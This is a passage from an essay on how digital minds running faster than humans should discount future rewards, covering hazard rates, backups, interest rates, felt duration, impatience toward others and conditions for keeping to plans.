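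Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once. At a constant hazard, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run, so agents should succeed twice in a row at one-hour tasks as often as they succeed once at two-hour tasks. If the hazard rises during a task, one long run is riskier than two runs of half the length, so the success rates match when the long task is less than twice the length of the short one. In one release of data from METR, the research organisation whose measurements Ord had used, five leading models fitted the rising pattern. In a later release, the pattern depended on how METR had obtained its figures for how long the tasks take humans. Zhao adds that a rising pattern could also appear if human time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for an AI.

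The combined formula can accommodate either outcome. If the hazard changes as a mind runs, a running total of the hazard over kt subjective years replaces the term kh_s t. This total may no longer grow linearly, but it still depends on subjective time.

### Which risks belong in the rate

A risk of death adds its full amount to the discount rate only if nothing can make up for the loss. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, work this out for humans, who face a yearly chance m of dying individually and a chance M that the whole species dies out. People who care only about themselves discount at roughly m + M, since either event ends their enjoyment. For people who care equally about their descendants, births can make up for deaths. If the family stays the same size, m drops out and the discount rate is M alone. Growiec and Prettner also model the interests of a gene. A child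 carries half the parent's genes and so only partly replaces the parent, which means that m counts in part.

A digital mind can keep backups, which replace it more fully than a child replaces a parent. Suppose it cares about its projects but not about which copy completes them, and a sound backup always takes over after a computing fault. Independent running faults then no longer count towards the combined rate, which at k = 1,000 falls from 101% to 1% a year. For a mind that cares only about continuing its current run, the rate stays at 101%.

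Whether a danger comes from outside or from running does not determine whether it affects one copy or all of them. A power failure at one site comes from outside, but a copy in another city survives it. Value drift comes from running, and extra copies give no protection if it results from a flaw they all have. If half of h_s were shared in this way, the rate at k = 1,000 would be 51%. The effect of speed on an agent with backups therefore depends largely on how often its copies fail together.

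Growiec and Prettner stress that the calculation uses the hazard an agent believes it faces. For a digital mind, this includes a belief about its own speed, and the evidence on language models showed that it may have no way to observe that speed. A mind running at a speed of 1,000 that believes its speed is 1 would use a rate of 1.1% when it should use 101%.

### Krugman's merchant

The question about interest has a cleaner answer, which the economist Paul Krugman worked out in 1978 for interstellar trade. In *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, published in 2010, he considers a merchant on the planet Trantor who might send a cargo to Earth, exchange it there and sell the goods that come back. The ship travels close to the speed of light, so less time passes on board than on the planets. To decide whether the voyage is worthwhile, the merchant has to compare the proceeds with the interest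 the outlay would have earned, and that interest differs depending on whether it is calculated by the ship's clock or the planets' clocks.

Suppose the round trip at 0.8 of the speed of light takes 50 years by the planets' clocks and 50 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 30 years by the ship's. At 3% interest, the voyage must return 1.03⁵⁰ = 4.38 times the outlay if the planets' years count, but only 1.03³⁰ = 2.43 times if the ship's years count. A cargo that triples the merchant's money is therefore worth carrying only if the ship's years count.

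Krugman starts from the reason for charging interest, which is that the merchant could have bought a bond instead. A bond left on Trantor would grow for the 50 years the ship is away and pay 4.38 times what it cost. A merchant who travels with the cargo ages 30 years and triples the outlay, but would have earned more from the bond, whose return doesn't depend on the time that passes on board. Krugman therefore concludes, in his First Fundamental Theorem of Interstellar Trade, that interest on goods in transit should be calculated using clocks in the planets' shared frame of reference, not the ship's.

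The figure of 2.43 is wrong because it combines an interest rate per planet year with a number of ship years. Someone who counts in ship years can get the right answer by converting the rate too. Seen from the ship, the bond pays about 5.05% a year, and 30 years at that rate again comes to 4.38.

A merchant who settles on Earth will never return to Trantor to collect on the bond, but Krugman argues that the merchant can take the bond along and sell it to someone about to travel to Trantor. The buyer will pay according to what the bond will be worth on arrival. If shipping is competitive and interest is its only cost, the merchant does equally well from carrying cargo or the bond. The theorem then needs only some travellers in each direction, and nobody has to make the round trip.

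### A fast mind with access to a bond market

Krugman's argument also applies to a digital mind because it depends only on a bond that grows by an outside clock. The merchant's clock runs at 0.6 times the rate of the planets' clocks, whereas a mind at k = 1,000 runs 1,000 times as fast as the outside clock. For that mind, a bond paying 3% per calendar year pays about 0.003% per subjective year. The forum post about the civilisation that spreads at light speed omits this conversion, which is the merchant's mistake in the opposite direction.

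Suppose the units in the earlier choice between 100 now and 110 in ten days are money, which the fast copy can borrow and lend at 3% a year. It still discounts by its own clock, so the 110 would be worth 48.38 to it if it had to wait ten days to spend it. But it can borrow 109.91 against the 110 today, spend the loan at once and repay the lender when the 110 arrives. It then has 109.91 to spend immediately instead of 100, so even a mind that wanted to spend everything within the hour should choose the later payment.

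The same reasoning applies to any investment whose returns the agent can borrow against. However fast or impatient the agent is, it should value the investment at the market rate, because doing so makes the agent as rich as possible. It can then decide when to spend. Economists have long separated these two decisions for firms, whose owners can agree on the most valuable project even if some want money now and others want to save.

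The agent's own clock governs the second decision. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, derive the standard condition for the best spending plan, known as the Keynes–Ramsey rule. For an agent that earns interest r and discounts by its subjective clock, spending should grow each calendar year at the rate

(r − ρk)/η,

where η measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as spending rises. Let r and ρ both be 3% and η be 1, and leave risk aside. At human speed the two rates cancel and spending stays level. At k = 1,000 the growth rate is −2,997%, so spending halves about every 8.4 days and the mind soon runs through most of its wealth. With a wall-clock impatience of 3% per calendar year, spending would stay level at every speed. All of these minds would nevertheless agree on which investments are worth making.

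The separation holds only where the agent can borrow against the reward. A mind that cannot borrow must choose between 100 now and a later 110 that it values at 48.38, so it takes the 100. Lenders may well hesitate over a borrower whose risk of failure is 101% a year, unless they have a claim on the 110. Many rewards, such as the satisfaction of finishing a proof, cannot be borrowed against at all, so the agent's own discount rate still determines how much they are worth to it. A large population of fast agents might shift the interest rate, but each agent would still take the going rate as given.

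### Leaving discounting to the world model

If every risk and every return has its own clock, it may be better to describe them directly than to use a discount function. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, report a similar view from Legg and Hutter, that a separate discount function is unnecessary because the environment can already contain both the preference for earlier rewards and the risk of waiting for later ones.

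Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) had a different purpose, to define intelligence as success across every kind of task. For any horizon, some task needs a longer one, so a fixed discount factor would limit the definition arbitrarily. In their account, discounting keeps the sum of an endless series of rewards finite and expresses a preference about timing. They instead keep the sum finite by admitting only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and they treat any preference about timing as already built into the rewards.

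*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that there is no practical way to know whether a given program will respect the limit, so it instead uses fixed-length trials without discounting. Lattimore and Hutter add that a discount function lets whoever controls an agent explicitly adjust how short-sighted the agent is.

For risk, though, the proposal is an improvement. Suppose a mind's data centre will move in June, with a 5% chance of losing the mind for good. Every reward that depends on its survival should have a weight of 1 before the move and 0.95 afterwards. A discount rate of 5% a year would wrongly reduce the weight of rewards due in May and keep reducing the weight of later ones after the danger had passed. A single rate also applies risks to rewards they don't threaten. For example, it would discount a harvest because a debtor is unreliable. The combined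 formula conveniently summarises constant dangers that threaten every reward equally, and a world model can handle the rest.

Suppose again that a mind offered 100 now or 110 in ten days cannot borrow against the later payment and can collect it only if it is still running. With the hazards from the table and no impatience, the expected value of waiting is 109.97 at human speed and 107.00 at k = 1,000, so both copies wait. Neither copy has to choose a clock, because each hazard rate already has a unit of time. Converting all the rates into subjective years would give the same two values.

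Pure time preference is the part of discounting that requires a choice of clock. If both copies also have an impatience of 3% a year, no fact about wars, faults or bond prices determines whether those are calendar years or subjective ones. Building the impatience into the rewards, as *Universal Intelligence* allows, does not remove the choice, because whoever writes that a reward loses 3% of its value for each year of delay still has to say which kind of year.

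The size of that part is uncertain, even for humans. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis in which people in experiments discount at about 33% a year on average, whereas macroeconomic models typically use about 5%. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, mortality alone predicts rates 10 to 100 times lower than those observed. They suggest that missed opportunities, unpredictable incomes and closeness to bare subsistence explain much of the gap, and they show that an observer cannot tell from an agent's choices whether a reward grows more slowly or the agent discounts it faster. If they are right, much of the impatience an emulation inherits from a human brain is a response to hunger, illness and unsteady wages. An emulation that no longer faces those conditions would do better to replace that part of its impatience with estimates of its own hazards than to convert it to another clock.

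## Should pure impatience follow the agent's own clock?

If we set aside risk and interest, the fast copy's choice between 100 now and 110 in ten days depends only on its impatience. Taking the 100 is either a mistake or a sensible refusal to wait 27 subjective years for 10% more. Philosophers have written little about this case, but a good deal about what makes a delay long and whether an outcome's nearness in time is a reason to prefer it.

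### A dislike of waiting

If impatience is a dislike of waiting, it applies only when someone is waiting. The economist Tyler Cowen (2007), in *Caring about the Distant Future*, uses this point against discounting the welfare of later generations. Our great-great-grandchildren will not receive any benefits for a long time, but they are not waiting impatiently in the meantime. A mind that has been switched off is not waiting either. Only the subjective clock excludes the years it spends switched off, as the reply in the cryonics thread did for years in the freezer.

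But a dislike of waiting is a feeling, so an agent can count it directly. Suppose the fast copy feels one unit of displeasure for each subjective year it waits. The later offer is then worth 110 minus 27, or 83, so the copy takes the 100 without using a discount function.

Disliking a wait affects the choice differently from a discount rate. If the offer were 1,000 now or 1,100 in ten days, the dislike would still subtract only 27 units, and the copy would choose to wait. A discount rate of 3% per subjective year would reduce the 1,100 to 484, so the copy would take the 1,000. A copy with 27 years of absorbing work ahead of it might not mind the wait. The dislike of waiting is therefore a good reason to measure waits in subjective time, but not to shrink every later reward by a fixed percentage per subjective year.

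### The same program at two speeds

Another argument for the subjective clock does not depend on feelings about waiting. Suppose a mind lives in a virtual world that speeds up along with it, with no outside input. It can have 100 units of pleasure after one subjective year or 120 after ten. If it ought to discount at 3% per calendar year, then at human speed the options are worth 97.0 and 88.9, and it should take the earlier one. At k = 1,000 they are worth almost exactly 100 and 120, and it should wait. But the mind runs the same computation on the same inputs at both speeds, so it makes the same choice. At one of those speeds the choice must be wrong, and the mind has no way of finding out. Under the subjective rule, the options are worth 97.0 and 88.9 at any speed.

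A defender of the wall clock can answer that agents often choose badly because they lack a relevant fact, and that a mind's running speed is one such fact. The argument against the wall clock therefore also needs the premise that speed makes no difference to how good the mind's life is.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen disputes a premise of this kind in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, which is about how long an experience lasts rather than how long it is delayed. In the paper's main example, tiny probes record everything that happens in the brain of a woman named Simone, from birth to death. People later simulate her whole life at different speeds, so that some runs finish within an hour and others take decades. Many readers find it obvious that her pleasures and pains add up to the same amount in every run.

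One defence of that intuition is that every run performs the same computation. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, passes through a sequence of states, and the model does not represent how long it spends in each. If a mind is a computation of this sort, the time taken should not matter. Mogensen replies that the absence of time is a well-known limitation of the model. Critics have long cited it as an objection to the theory that minds are computers, and defenders respond by adding assumptions about how long the brain takes over each operation. Conscious experience takes time too, so a model without durations is incomplete, and the omission is no evidence that time is irrelevant.

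Another defence is that Simone could not tell the runs apart. Mogensen objects by imagining a mind that feels a constant pain for one second and remembers only the last few milliseconds. A second mind feels the same pain for two seconds. If we match each instant t in the shorter pain with instant 2t in the longer one, neither mind can tell the matched instants apart, but the longer pain is surely worse.

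These replies show that the premise needs an argument, but not that it is false. In the two-second example, the longer pain could involve twice as much computation, in which case it also lasts twice as long in subjective time. The disputed case is a one-second program run at half speed, where it is much less obvious that the slower run is worse.

### Does felt duration matter?

One might say instead that a fast mind's life contains more felt duration. Mogensen considers two accounts of felt duration and doubts that it matters in itself on either.

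On the cognitive account, time seems to slow down when thoughts speed up relative to outside events. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour reported that the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. Mogensen thinks the account plausibly explains this feeling, but sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer is thinking faster. Faster thinking could make a pain more intense, but that is a separate effect from making it seem longer. The account also seems to imply that a fast mind in an equally fast virtual world would notice nothing unusual, because its thoughts would keep their normal pace relative to what it perceives.

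On the frame account, experience comes in separate frames, somewhat like a film, and an event feels longer if it takes up more of them. Mogensen objects that a mind with continuous experience would have no frames to count, yet eight hours of pain would still be worse for it than one second. More frames would make an hour of pain worse if each frame were a flash of pain surrounded by unconsciousness, since the flashes would fill more of the hour. But if the flashes and gaps start out equally long, closing every gap only doubles the pain, rather than increasing it a thousandfold, and it does so by increasing the wall-clock time spent in pain.

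*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the intuition that Mogensen rejects. The thesis asks readers to imagine waking up in an amusement arcade and learning that their life so far was a game lasting a few minutes. Few would accept that the joys and sufferings of that life mattered only as much as a few minutes' worth. False memories of a long life would be different, because most of the remembered joys and sufferings would never have happened.

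The thesis traces the disagreement to two ways of thinking about welfare. If a mind is a container that holds welfare, its total is the welfare at each moment, E(t), added up over ordinary time: ∫E(t) dt. If welfare matters because it happens to somebody, one should also count how much of that somebody there is, and a faster mind gets through more of its life in each second. With running speed as the measure, the total becomes

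∫E(t) k(t) dt,

which makes an hour of pain at k = 1,000 a thousand times as bad. Mogensen's answer, which the thesis reports, is that people may be their feelings more than their thoughts, and faster thinking need not mean that more feeling takes place. The thesis leaves this objection partly open. I would not expect either side's argument to convert someone who starts from the other side's intuition.

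The dispute matters less for discounting than it seems to, because what a reward is worth on arrival is a separate question from how far away it is, as in Tomasik's thread. Suppose somebody promises the fast copy a subjective year of pleasure, starting in ten calendar days. On Mogensen's view this is worth under nine hours of pleasure, and on the thesis's view it is worth a full year. Discounting at 3% per subjective year cuts either figure by 56%, while discounting at 3% per calendar year cuts either by 0.08%.

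### Fading ties to a later self

The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested a reason for discounting that works more gradually. Memories, intentions and character traits connect people to their later selves. As these connections weaken, it may be reasonable to care less about the later self. *Rationality and Future Discounting*, a paper in the journal *Topoi*, calls something like this the best justification for discounting, because less of you will be around to enjoy a distant reward.

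A mind's connections to its later selves weaken through experience, which fits the subjective clock. A century in storage leaves a mind's memories unchanged, while a mind at k = 1,000 could change as much in nine hours as a person does in a year. There is also some evidence that people regard their later selves partly as strangers. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, cites studies in which people's mental picture of their future self was often closer to their picture of another person than to that of their present self. But this could equally be a failure of imagination, which a person might wish to correct.

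*Rationality and Future Discounting* argues that the usual version of the idea, which counts psychological continuity as well as direct connections, makes an agent exploitable. Continuity is the overlapping chain of connections that links a child to the old woman she becomes, even if she no longer remembers her childhood. A simple model shows how the problem could arise. Suppose half of an agent's concern for its later self rests on continuity and never fades, while the other half fades at 10% per subjective year. The overall discount rate starts at 5% but falls to about 1.2% after 20 years. The agent therefore prefers 100 now to 103 in a year, but prefers 103 in 21 years to 100 in 20 years. If it keeps the same discount function, it will switch to preferring the 100 once the 20 years have passed.

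Dropping continuity from the reasons would help only if direct connections faded at a steady rate. In a digital mind they might not, since a year of routine calculation could leave its character almost untouched and one bad week could transform it. If the mind planned to restore itself from today's backup in ten years, the restored self would be as closely connected to the present one as tomorrow's self is, so the weight given to rewards would have to rise again at that point. Parfit's idea therefore supports discounting by psychological change, for which subjective time is only a rough substitute.

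### Which computation would count?

Anyone who discounts by subjective time has to decide how to measure it. Mogensen doubts that conscious thought comes in natural units. Asking which of two very different minds has done more thinking may be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. An emulated brain avoids part of this problem because the original brain provides a scale. For other designs, the most obvious measures are the number of steps that must happen in sequence and the total number of operations.

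Suppose a planning program examines 1,000 options, each of which takes an hour. The work takes 1,000 hours on one processor and one hour on 1,000 processors, with the same number of operations. If impatience is a dislike of waiting, the program's clock should count serial steps rather than total operations, because extra processors don't make the hour any longer for the program. Counting total operations would also, oddly, make a program twice as impatient if it ran every calculation twice to catch errors.

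Parfit's reason supports a different count, because if each of the 1,000 processors learned something and the program then pooled the lessons, it might change as much in that hour as it would have over 1,000 hours of serial work. The argument from identical programs cannot decide between the two counts, since two runs of the same program match on both. It is probably safest to measure waiting in serial steps, as the definition of subjective time does, and to treat psychological change separately.

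### What distorted time does to human patience

Humans can't change how fast their brains run, but a delay can still seem longer or shorter to them. Bradford, Dolan and Galizzi (2014), in *Looking Ahead*, measured how long delays seemed to people and how much they discounted delayed payments. In a laboratory in London, 178 volunteers marked on a 152-millimetre line how long delays of one day to a year felt. They also made 108 choices between £100, paid today or tomorrow, and a larger sum later. Each volunteer had a 5% chance of being paid according to one of their choices, by a cheque that the bank would not honour before the due date.

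The researchers then estimated yearly discount rates in two ways, first with the calendar length of each delay and then with its felt length.

| Delay | Yearly rate using calendar time | Yearly rate using felt time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 111% | 23% |
| 1 week | 95% | 15% |
| 4 weeks | 90% | 14% |
| 13 weeks | 77% | 12% |
| 26 weeks | 64% | 12% |
| 1 year | 57% | 12% |

The volunteers' discount rates fell steadily as the delay grew when the delay was measured in calendar time. When the rates were recalculated using how long each delay felt, they were statistically indistinguishable from one week onwards, although people were still more impatient over a single day.

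The explanation is that long delays felt compressed, so a year seemed much less than twice as long as six months. Mitra and Srivastava, in *Changes in time preference may simply be induced by changes in time*, perception (2024), set out the mathematics, following earlier work by Taiki Takahashi. If felt time grows with the logarithm of calendar time, as α ln(1 + βt), then constant discounting at rate r on the felt scale gives the weight

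exp(−rα ln(1 + βt)) = (1 + βt)^(−rα).

This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so a steady rate on one clock looks like a declining rate on the other.

The levels in the right-hand column are harder to accept than the shape. Bradford and colleagues assume that one day feels like one day and express the other delays as multiples of it. Their formula implies that a one-day delay should have the same rate in both columns, and that compressed delays should have higher rates in felt time. But the right-hand estimates are lower throughout. A later step in the estimation seems to have caused this, and it may also have affected the shape.

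Mitra and Srivastava simulated an agent choosing between 100 now and 150 in a year, and varied whether the year felt like 180, 365 or 545 days. An agent that waits nine times out of ten when the year feels normal has, by their formulas, a discount rate of about 38% a year. If the year feels like 545 days, the same agent almost never waits. An observer who measured the delay by the calendar would conclude that the agent's rate had risen to 57%. This result is built into the model, because the weight on the later reward depends only on the rate multiplied by the felt delay. It still usefully illustrates that choices alone cannot distinguish an agent with a higher discount rate from one for which time seems longer.

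Consumer experiments offer stronger causal evidence. Li, Lin and colleagues, in *Time is shrinking in the eye of AI*, found that people became less patient after dealing with an adviser they believed to be an AI. The proposed explanation is that people associate computers with speed, which speeds up their internal clock while they wait for an answer and makes later delays seem longer. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient*, describes how participants imagined booking a holiday and waited 20 seconds for advice from either a human specialist or a chatbot. They then chose between $30 at once and $35 in four weeks. Those with the chatbot chose the immediate money more often and said that the four weeks felt further away.

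The effect disappeared when the researchers said the chatbot had been programmed to take extra time over its analysis. It also disappeared when the advice came instantly instead of after 15 seconds, and when the offer gave a calendar date such as October 17 instead of "one month". These results make it more likely that the effect came from the sense of time and not from a general dislike of chatbots.

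A slower sense of time does not always make people impatient, though. In *Slowing Time, Shaping the Future*, Errmann, Seo and colleagues found that mindfulness, a practice of attending calmly to the present, made time seem to pass more slowly. People felt they had plenty of time and were more willing to wait. Whether a long subjective future feels like a burden or like plenty seems to depend on the person's state of mind.

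An emulated brain would presumably start with these habits. If nothing revealed its speed, an emulation of one of the London volunteers would put its marks in the same places on the line at k = 1,000 as at k = 1. It would at first read "four weeks" as a human does, then discover that four weeks hold about 77 years of its thinking. With experience, it might come to see calendar delays as enormous and become less patient about them. The consumer experiments make that a reasonable guess, but they changed how long a few weeks seemed to people whose brains ran at normal speed. Applying their results to a whole brain running a thousand times faster is a very long extrapolation.

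Better data could not settle which clock is rational either. A shopper who learns that a chatbot has made a month seem longer might treat the feeling as an illusion and correct for it, as the participants who saw a date in effect did. Someone who thinks that felt time is what matters would have no reason to correct it. Both would recognise the human tendency described in the experiments, but they disagree about whether to follow it.

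### Events that do not depend on the agent's speed

The case for the wall clock is strongest when the reward goes to someone else. Lloyd imagines a person trapped for life in a bunker with two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days. The other will destroy a town in seventy years, when it will have 6,000 people. The person can disarm only one. Many people Lloyd asked would save the smaller town, which would be destroyed first.

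Suppose the choice falls instead to a digital mind that discounts other people's lives at 0.01% per subjective year. It would value the two towns equally at a calendar rate of about 0.26% a year. At human speed its calendar rate is only 0.01%, so it saves the 6,000. At 1,000 times human speed (k = 1,000), its calendar rate is 10%, so it saves the 5,000. A hardware upgrade can therefore change which town the mind saves, even though nothing about either town has changed. If the mind discounted at a fixed calendar rate, it would make the same choice at every speed.

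Lloyd defends the view that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives. Many philosophers accept that we owe more to our families, friends and compatriots than to strangers, and Lloyd argues that closeness in time could be a similar kind of relationship. Most philosophers reject this, but surveys give it some support. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick that Lloyd discusses, the median respondent thought a programme would have to save 324 lives a hundred years from now to match one that saved 100 lives this year, which is a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. But 64% in the same study called a death next year and a death in a hundred years equally bad. Lloyd answers that how bad a death is and how strong our duty is to prevent it are different questions.

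Lloyd's argument would support a calendar rate above zero, but the example of the upgraded mind shows only that hardware speed should not affect how much other people's lives count. An agent that does not discount those lives at all also meets this condition.

### Cowen's astronauts and the case for no discounting

Yudkowsky objects that discount rates in pure preferences amount to discrimination by date. If one poor family gets clean water in 2008 and a similar family gets it in 2009, it is hard to see why the first family's water should be 5% more important. Because the discount compounds, a rate of 5% a year makes saving one person from torture today worth the torture of 168 people a century later. At the same rate, saving the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake in 1600 would have been worth more than 1.2 billion lives in 2008.

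Cowen makes a similar calculation, in which one death 200 years from now counts as much as 131.5 deaths 300 years from now. He also quotes an example he devised with Parfit, in which you learn at 21 that you will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. In all these examples, a planner discounts other people's lives by the calendar. The results would be far worse if a fast mind discounted them by its own clock. At 3% per subjective year and k = 1,000, it would value one life today as highly as two lives eight and a half days later.

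Cowen adds astronauts to this case. A crew that travels close to the speed of light could return hardly aged after millions of years had passed on Earth. If we discount by the date on Earth, their safe landing is worth almost nothing to us now, so we have almost no reason to supply the fuel for it. Cowen thinks it very odd to care less about people the faster they travel.

Suppose two crews each age ten years on their voyages. One flies at 0.6 of the speed of light and lands after 12.5 Earth years, while the other flies at 0.995 and lands after about 100. A planner on Earth who discounts at 3% per Earth year gives the first landing a weight of 0.69 and the second a weight of 0.05. If the crews discount at the same rate by time on board, each gives its own landing a weight of 0.74. The example is therefore an objection to discounting by the wall clock, but not to subjective discounting by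 someone on the ship.

Cowen's objection is harder to avoid for a subjective discounter on Earth. A human planner's own clock agrees with Earth's, so the planner would give the landings the same weights of 0.69 and 0.05, and a planner at k = 1,000 would give both practically no weight. The planner could instead use the crew's clock and discount each individual's welfare by the time that individual experiences. This works for astronauts, but a planner deciding whether to protect a digital mind running at k = 1,000 from a fault one calendar year from now would have to discount its welfare by a thousand years. The faster the mind ran, the less its safety would matter, which is the same problem Cowen raised. A subjective discounter can better avoid it by discounting only its own experiences.

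### Are several patterns of discounting rational?

Many economists accept some impatience but insist that the discount rate stay constant. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Craig Callender (2018) builds what he considers the best case for a constant rate and then rejects it. He concludes that other patterns of discounting are often rational. Preston Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, agrees with much of this criticism. If two people may reasonably discount at different rates, it is unclear why one person must keep the same rate from January to March.

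Greene nevertheless thinks that the right rate is zero, because someone who prefers a smaller pleasure just for being nearer is choosing, on arbitrary grounds, a life that is worse by their own standards. According to Greene, Callender (2021) answers that nobody prefers nearness alone. People who think about the future also think about ageing and death, and every delay brings physical changes such as the growth of disorder. On this view, an argument against caring about "time itself" would apply only to creatures very unlike us.

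Greene replies that a bad reason is still bad when combined with good ones. Suppose someone prefers a fish and chip shop because it is cheap and because it is likely to cause food poisoning. The low price is a good reason, but the likelihood of food poisoning is still a bad one. Similarly, nearness in time can be an arbitrary reason even if nobody acts on it alone. Tim Smartt (2021) also thinks Callender gives too little support for rejecting the arbitrariness argument.

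I think Greene's reply succeeds, and digital minds make it stronger. A mind with good backups need not age and can estimate its risks separately, so it comes closer than any human to the pure case that Callender considers remote. Still, the reply shows only that we can ask whether nearness is a good reason for a preference. It doesn't prove that it isn't, and it won't persuade someone who thinks preferences need no justification. Greene accepts that such a person should allow changing discount rates too. The economists' requirement of a constant rate has little intuitive appeal on its own, so Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, tries to derive it from two premises suggested by the idea of temporal neutrality.

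If several patterns are permissible, an agent may use either clock or a mixture, and which it should use depends on what it happens to value. If Greene is right that the rate should be zero, the choice makes no difference, because zero is the only rate that stays the same when multiplied by k. The choice of clock is a serious problem only for those who accept some kinds of pure impatience but not others.

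### The agent's own experiences and the state of the world

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from treating all rewards alike. The dislike of waiting, the two runs of one program and the fading ties to a later self are all about experiences that the agent will have. The bunker and the astronauts, as seen from Earth, are about what happens to others. An agent could therefore discount its own experiences by subjective time and either discount other events by the calendar or not discount them at all. It would value its future as

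Σ aᵢ exp(−ρτ(tᵢ)) + Σ bⱼ exp(−δtⱼ),

where the a's are its own experiences, the b's are other things it cares about, and δ may be zero.

People also seem to separate their own impatience from their views on public policy. Lloyd cites a survey in which people who were more impatient about their own rewards were, if anything, less inclined to discount the future in public policy. Another study found no correlation between personal impatience and support for four policies aimed at the future.

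This division gives the fast copy a plausible answer to its original offer. If the units are its own pleasures, it may take the 100, provided that some impatience about one's own life is rational. If they are meals for hungry people who are equally badly off on both dates, it should wait for the 110, because its processor speed does not affect their hunger. Yudkowsky's and Cowen's examples no longer count against the copy's subjective impatience, but Greene's objection still does.

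Some rewards are hard to classify. A mind may want to prove a theorem for the pleasure of it, in which case its own clock applies, or it may just want the theorem proved, by anyone. If it wants both, it has to value the two separately.

Using two clocks also has a drawback, because it can lead an agent to reverse its own plans. Suppose the fast copy does not discount other people's welfare, discounts its own pleasures at 3% per subjective year, and otherwise counts the two equally. In ten days it will receive a gift that it can either keep, for 100 units of pleasure, or give away, for 80 units of welfare to others. Today it values its own future pleasure from the gift at only 44, so it plans to give the gift away. When the gift arrives, it values that pleasure at the full 100 and keeps the gift, though it has learned nothing new and its speed has not changed.

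## When does a change of speed make an agent reverse its plans?

An agent that discounts at a constant rate by its own clock can speed up, slow down or stop any number of times, even by a factor of a thousand, without reversing its plans, as long as it knows its future speed. The copy that planned to give its gift away and then kept it was running at a constant speed. Reversals have other causes, and the simplest is a wrong forecast of future speed.

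### The condition for keeping to a plan

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagined a person who has a fixed stock of goods to use up over the coming years. The person chooses the plan that looks best today but can reconsider it later. Strotz asked whether they would follow the plan if everything turned out as expected.

Whether a person reverses their plans depends on why they give each date the weight they do. They may care especially about champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday. That reason is as strong in March as in August, and weights tied to the calendar date in this way don't cause reversals. If they instead care less about it in March because September is far away, the weight grows as the date approaches. This causes reversals unless the weights on all dates grow in proportion, so that the person compares 1957 with 1958 in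 the same way in 1956 as in 1957. Strotz showed that if the weight depends only on distance in time, avoiding reversals requires a constant discount rate.

Lattimore and Hutter extended the result to agents that may use a completely different set of weights at each date. Let w_s(t) be the weight that an agent deciding at date s gives to a reward at date t. Their Theorem 13 states that the agent keeps to its plans in every possible environment exactly when, for each s, there is a number α_s such that

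w_s(t) = α_s w₀(t) for every t from s onwards.

For the agent to keep its plans, the later weights must be a rescaling of the original ones. If every weight doubles, for example, the value of every plan doubles too, so the same plan is still best.

An agent is sure to keep its plans only if it later rescales all its weights by the same factor α_s. Suppose instead that it starts with weights of 0.9 and 0.6 for two dates and later gives them weights of 1 and 0.75. The first date used to count 1.5 times as much as the second and now counts 1.33 times as much. If the agent can have either 100 on the first date or 140 on the second, it values them at 90 and 84 at the start and plans to take the 100. Later it values them at 100 and 105 and prefers the 140. Whenever the ratio changes, some pair of rewards will produce a reversal. The proof uses two rewards, one on each date, that the agent values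 equally at the start. A consistent agent must still value them equally later, so the ratio of their weights cannot have changed. This holds for every pair of dates, so all the weights must be rescaled by the same factor.

A program can satisfy the condition even if its weights change abruptly. For example, it is consistent if it gives every reward a weight of 1 until a fixed shutdown date and 0 afterwards. It would be inconsistent if it always counted only the rewards in the next ten days, because that cut-off moves forward every day.

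### A speed that the agent foresees

Suppose an agent discounts at rate ρ per subjective year and knows how fast it will run at every future date. On date s, the subjective delay before a reward on date t is τ(t) − τ(s), so the weight is

exp(−ρ[τ(t) − τ(s)]) = exp(ρτ(s)) · exp(−ρτ(t)).

The second factor on the right is the weight the agent gave the reward at the start. The first factor depends on the date of the decision but not on the date of the reward, so it is α_s, and the agent meets the condition. The derivation holds for any shape of τ, including that of a mind that runs at speed 1,000 on weekdays and is idle at weekends.

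Drouhin (2019), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, proved a similar result for people who decide continuously how much to spend and save. They keep to their plans only if the date of the decision enters their weights as a separate factor. One example is a person who values summer spending more than winter spending, so their discount rate rises and falls with the seasons.

In another example, a person of age s gives a reward at age t the weight s/t. At 20, this person gives a reward at age 40 a weight of 1/2 and one at age 80 a weight of 1/4. At 40, the weights are 1 for age 40 and 1/2 for age 80, so the earlier reward still counts twice as much. The weights fall steeply at first and then flatten out, as in hyperbolic discounting. Many economists associate hyperbolic discounting with broken resolutions, but this person never breaks one. Since s/t = exp(−[ln t − ln s]),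 the person discounts exponentially on a clock that reads the logarithm of their age. A mind would have such a clock if its running speed were inversely proportional to its age.

An observer who tracks only calendar time might wrongly expect such a mind to reverse its plans. *Positive Temporal Dependence of the Biological Clock Implies Hyperbolic Discounting* (Ray and Bossaerts, 2011) traces apparently inconsistent choices by humans and animals to an internal clock that differs from calendar time.

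The same condition explains why the copy abandons its plan to give the gift away. Over the ten days, the weight on its own pleasure from the gift rises from 0.44 to 1 while the weight on other people's welfare stays at 1, so the two weights do not change by the same factor. Groups whose members have different discount rates face the same difficulty. Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, shows that such a group can keep to its plans if the influence of its more impatient members shrinks over time. For the copy, this would mean still counting its own pleasure at 0.44 on day ten and giving the gift away as planned. But the weight would keep shrinking, and after one calendar year at k = 1,000 the copy would count its own pleasures at one ten-trillionth of other people's, in effect giving them up for good.

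### The choice between day 30 and day 40

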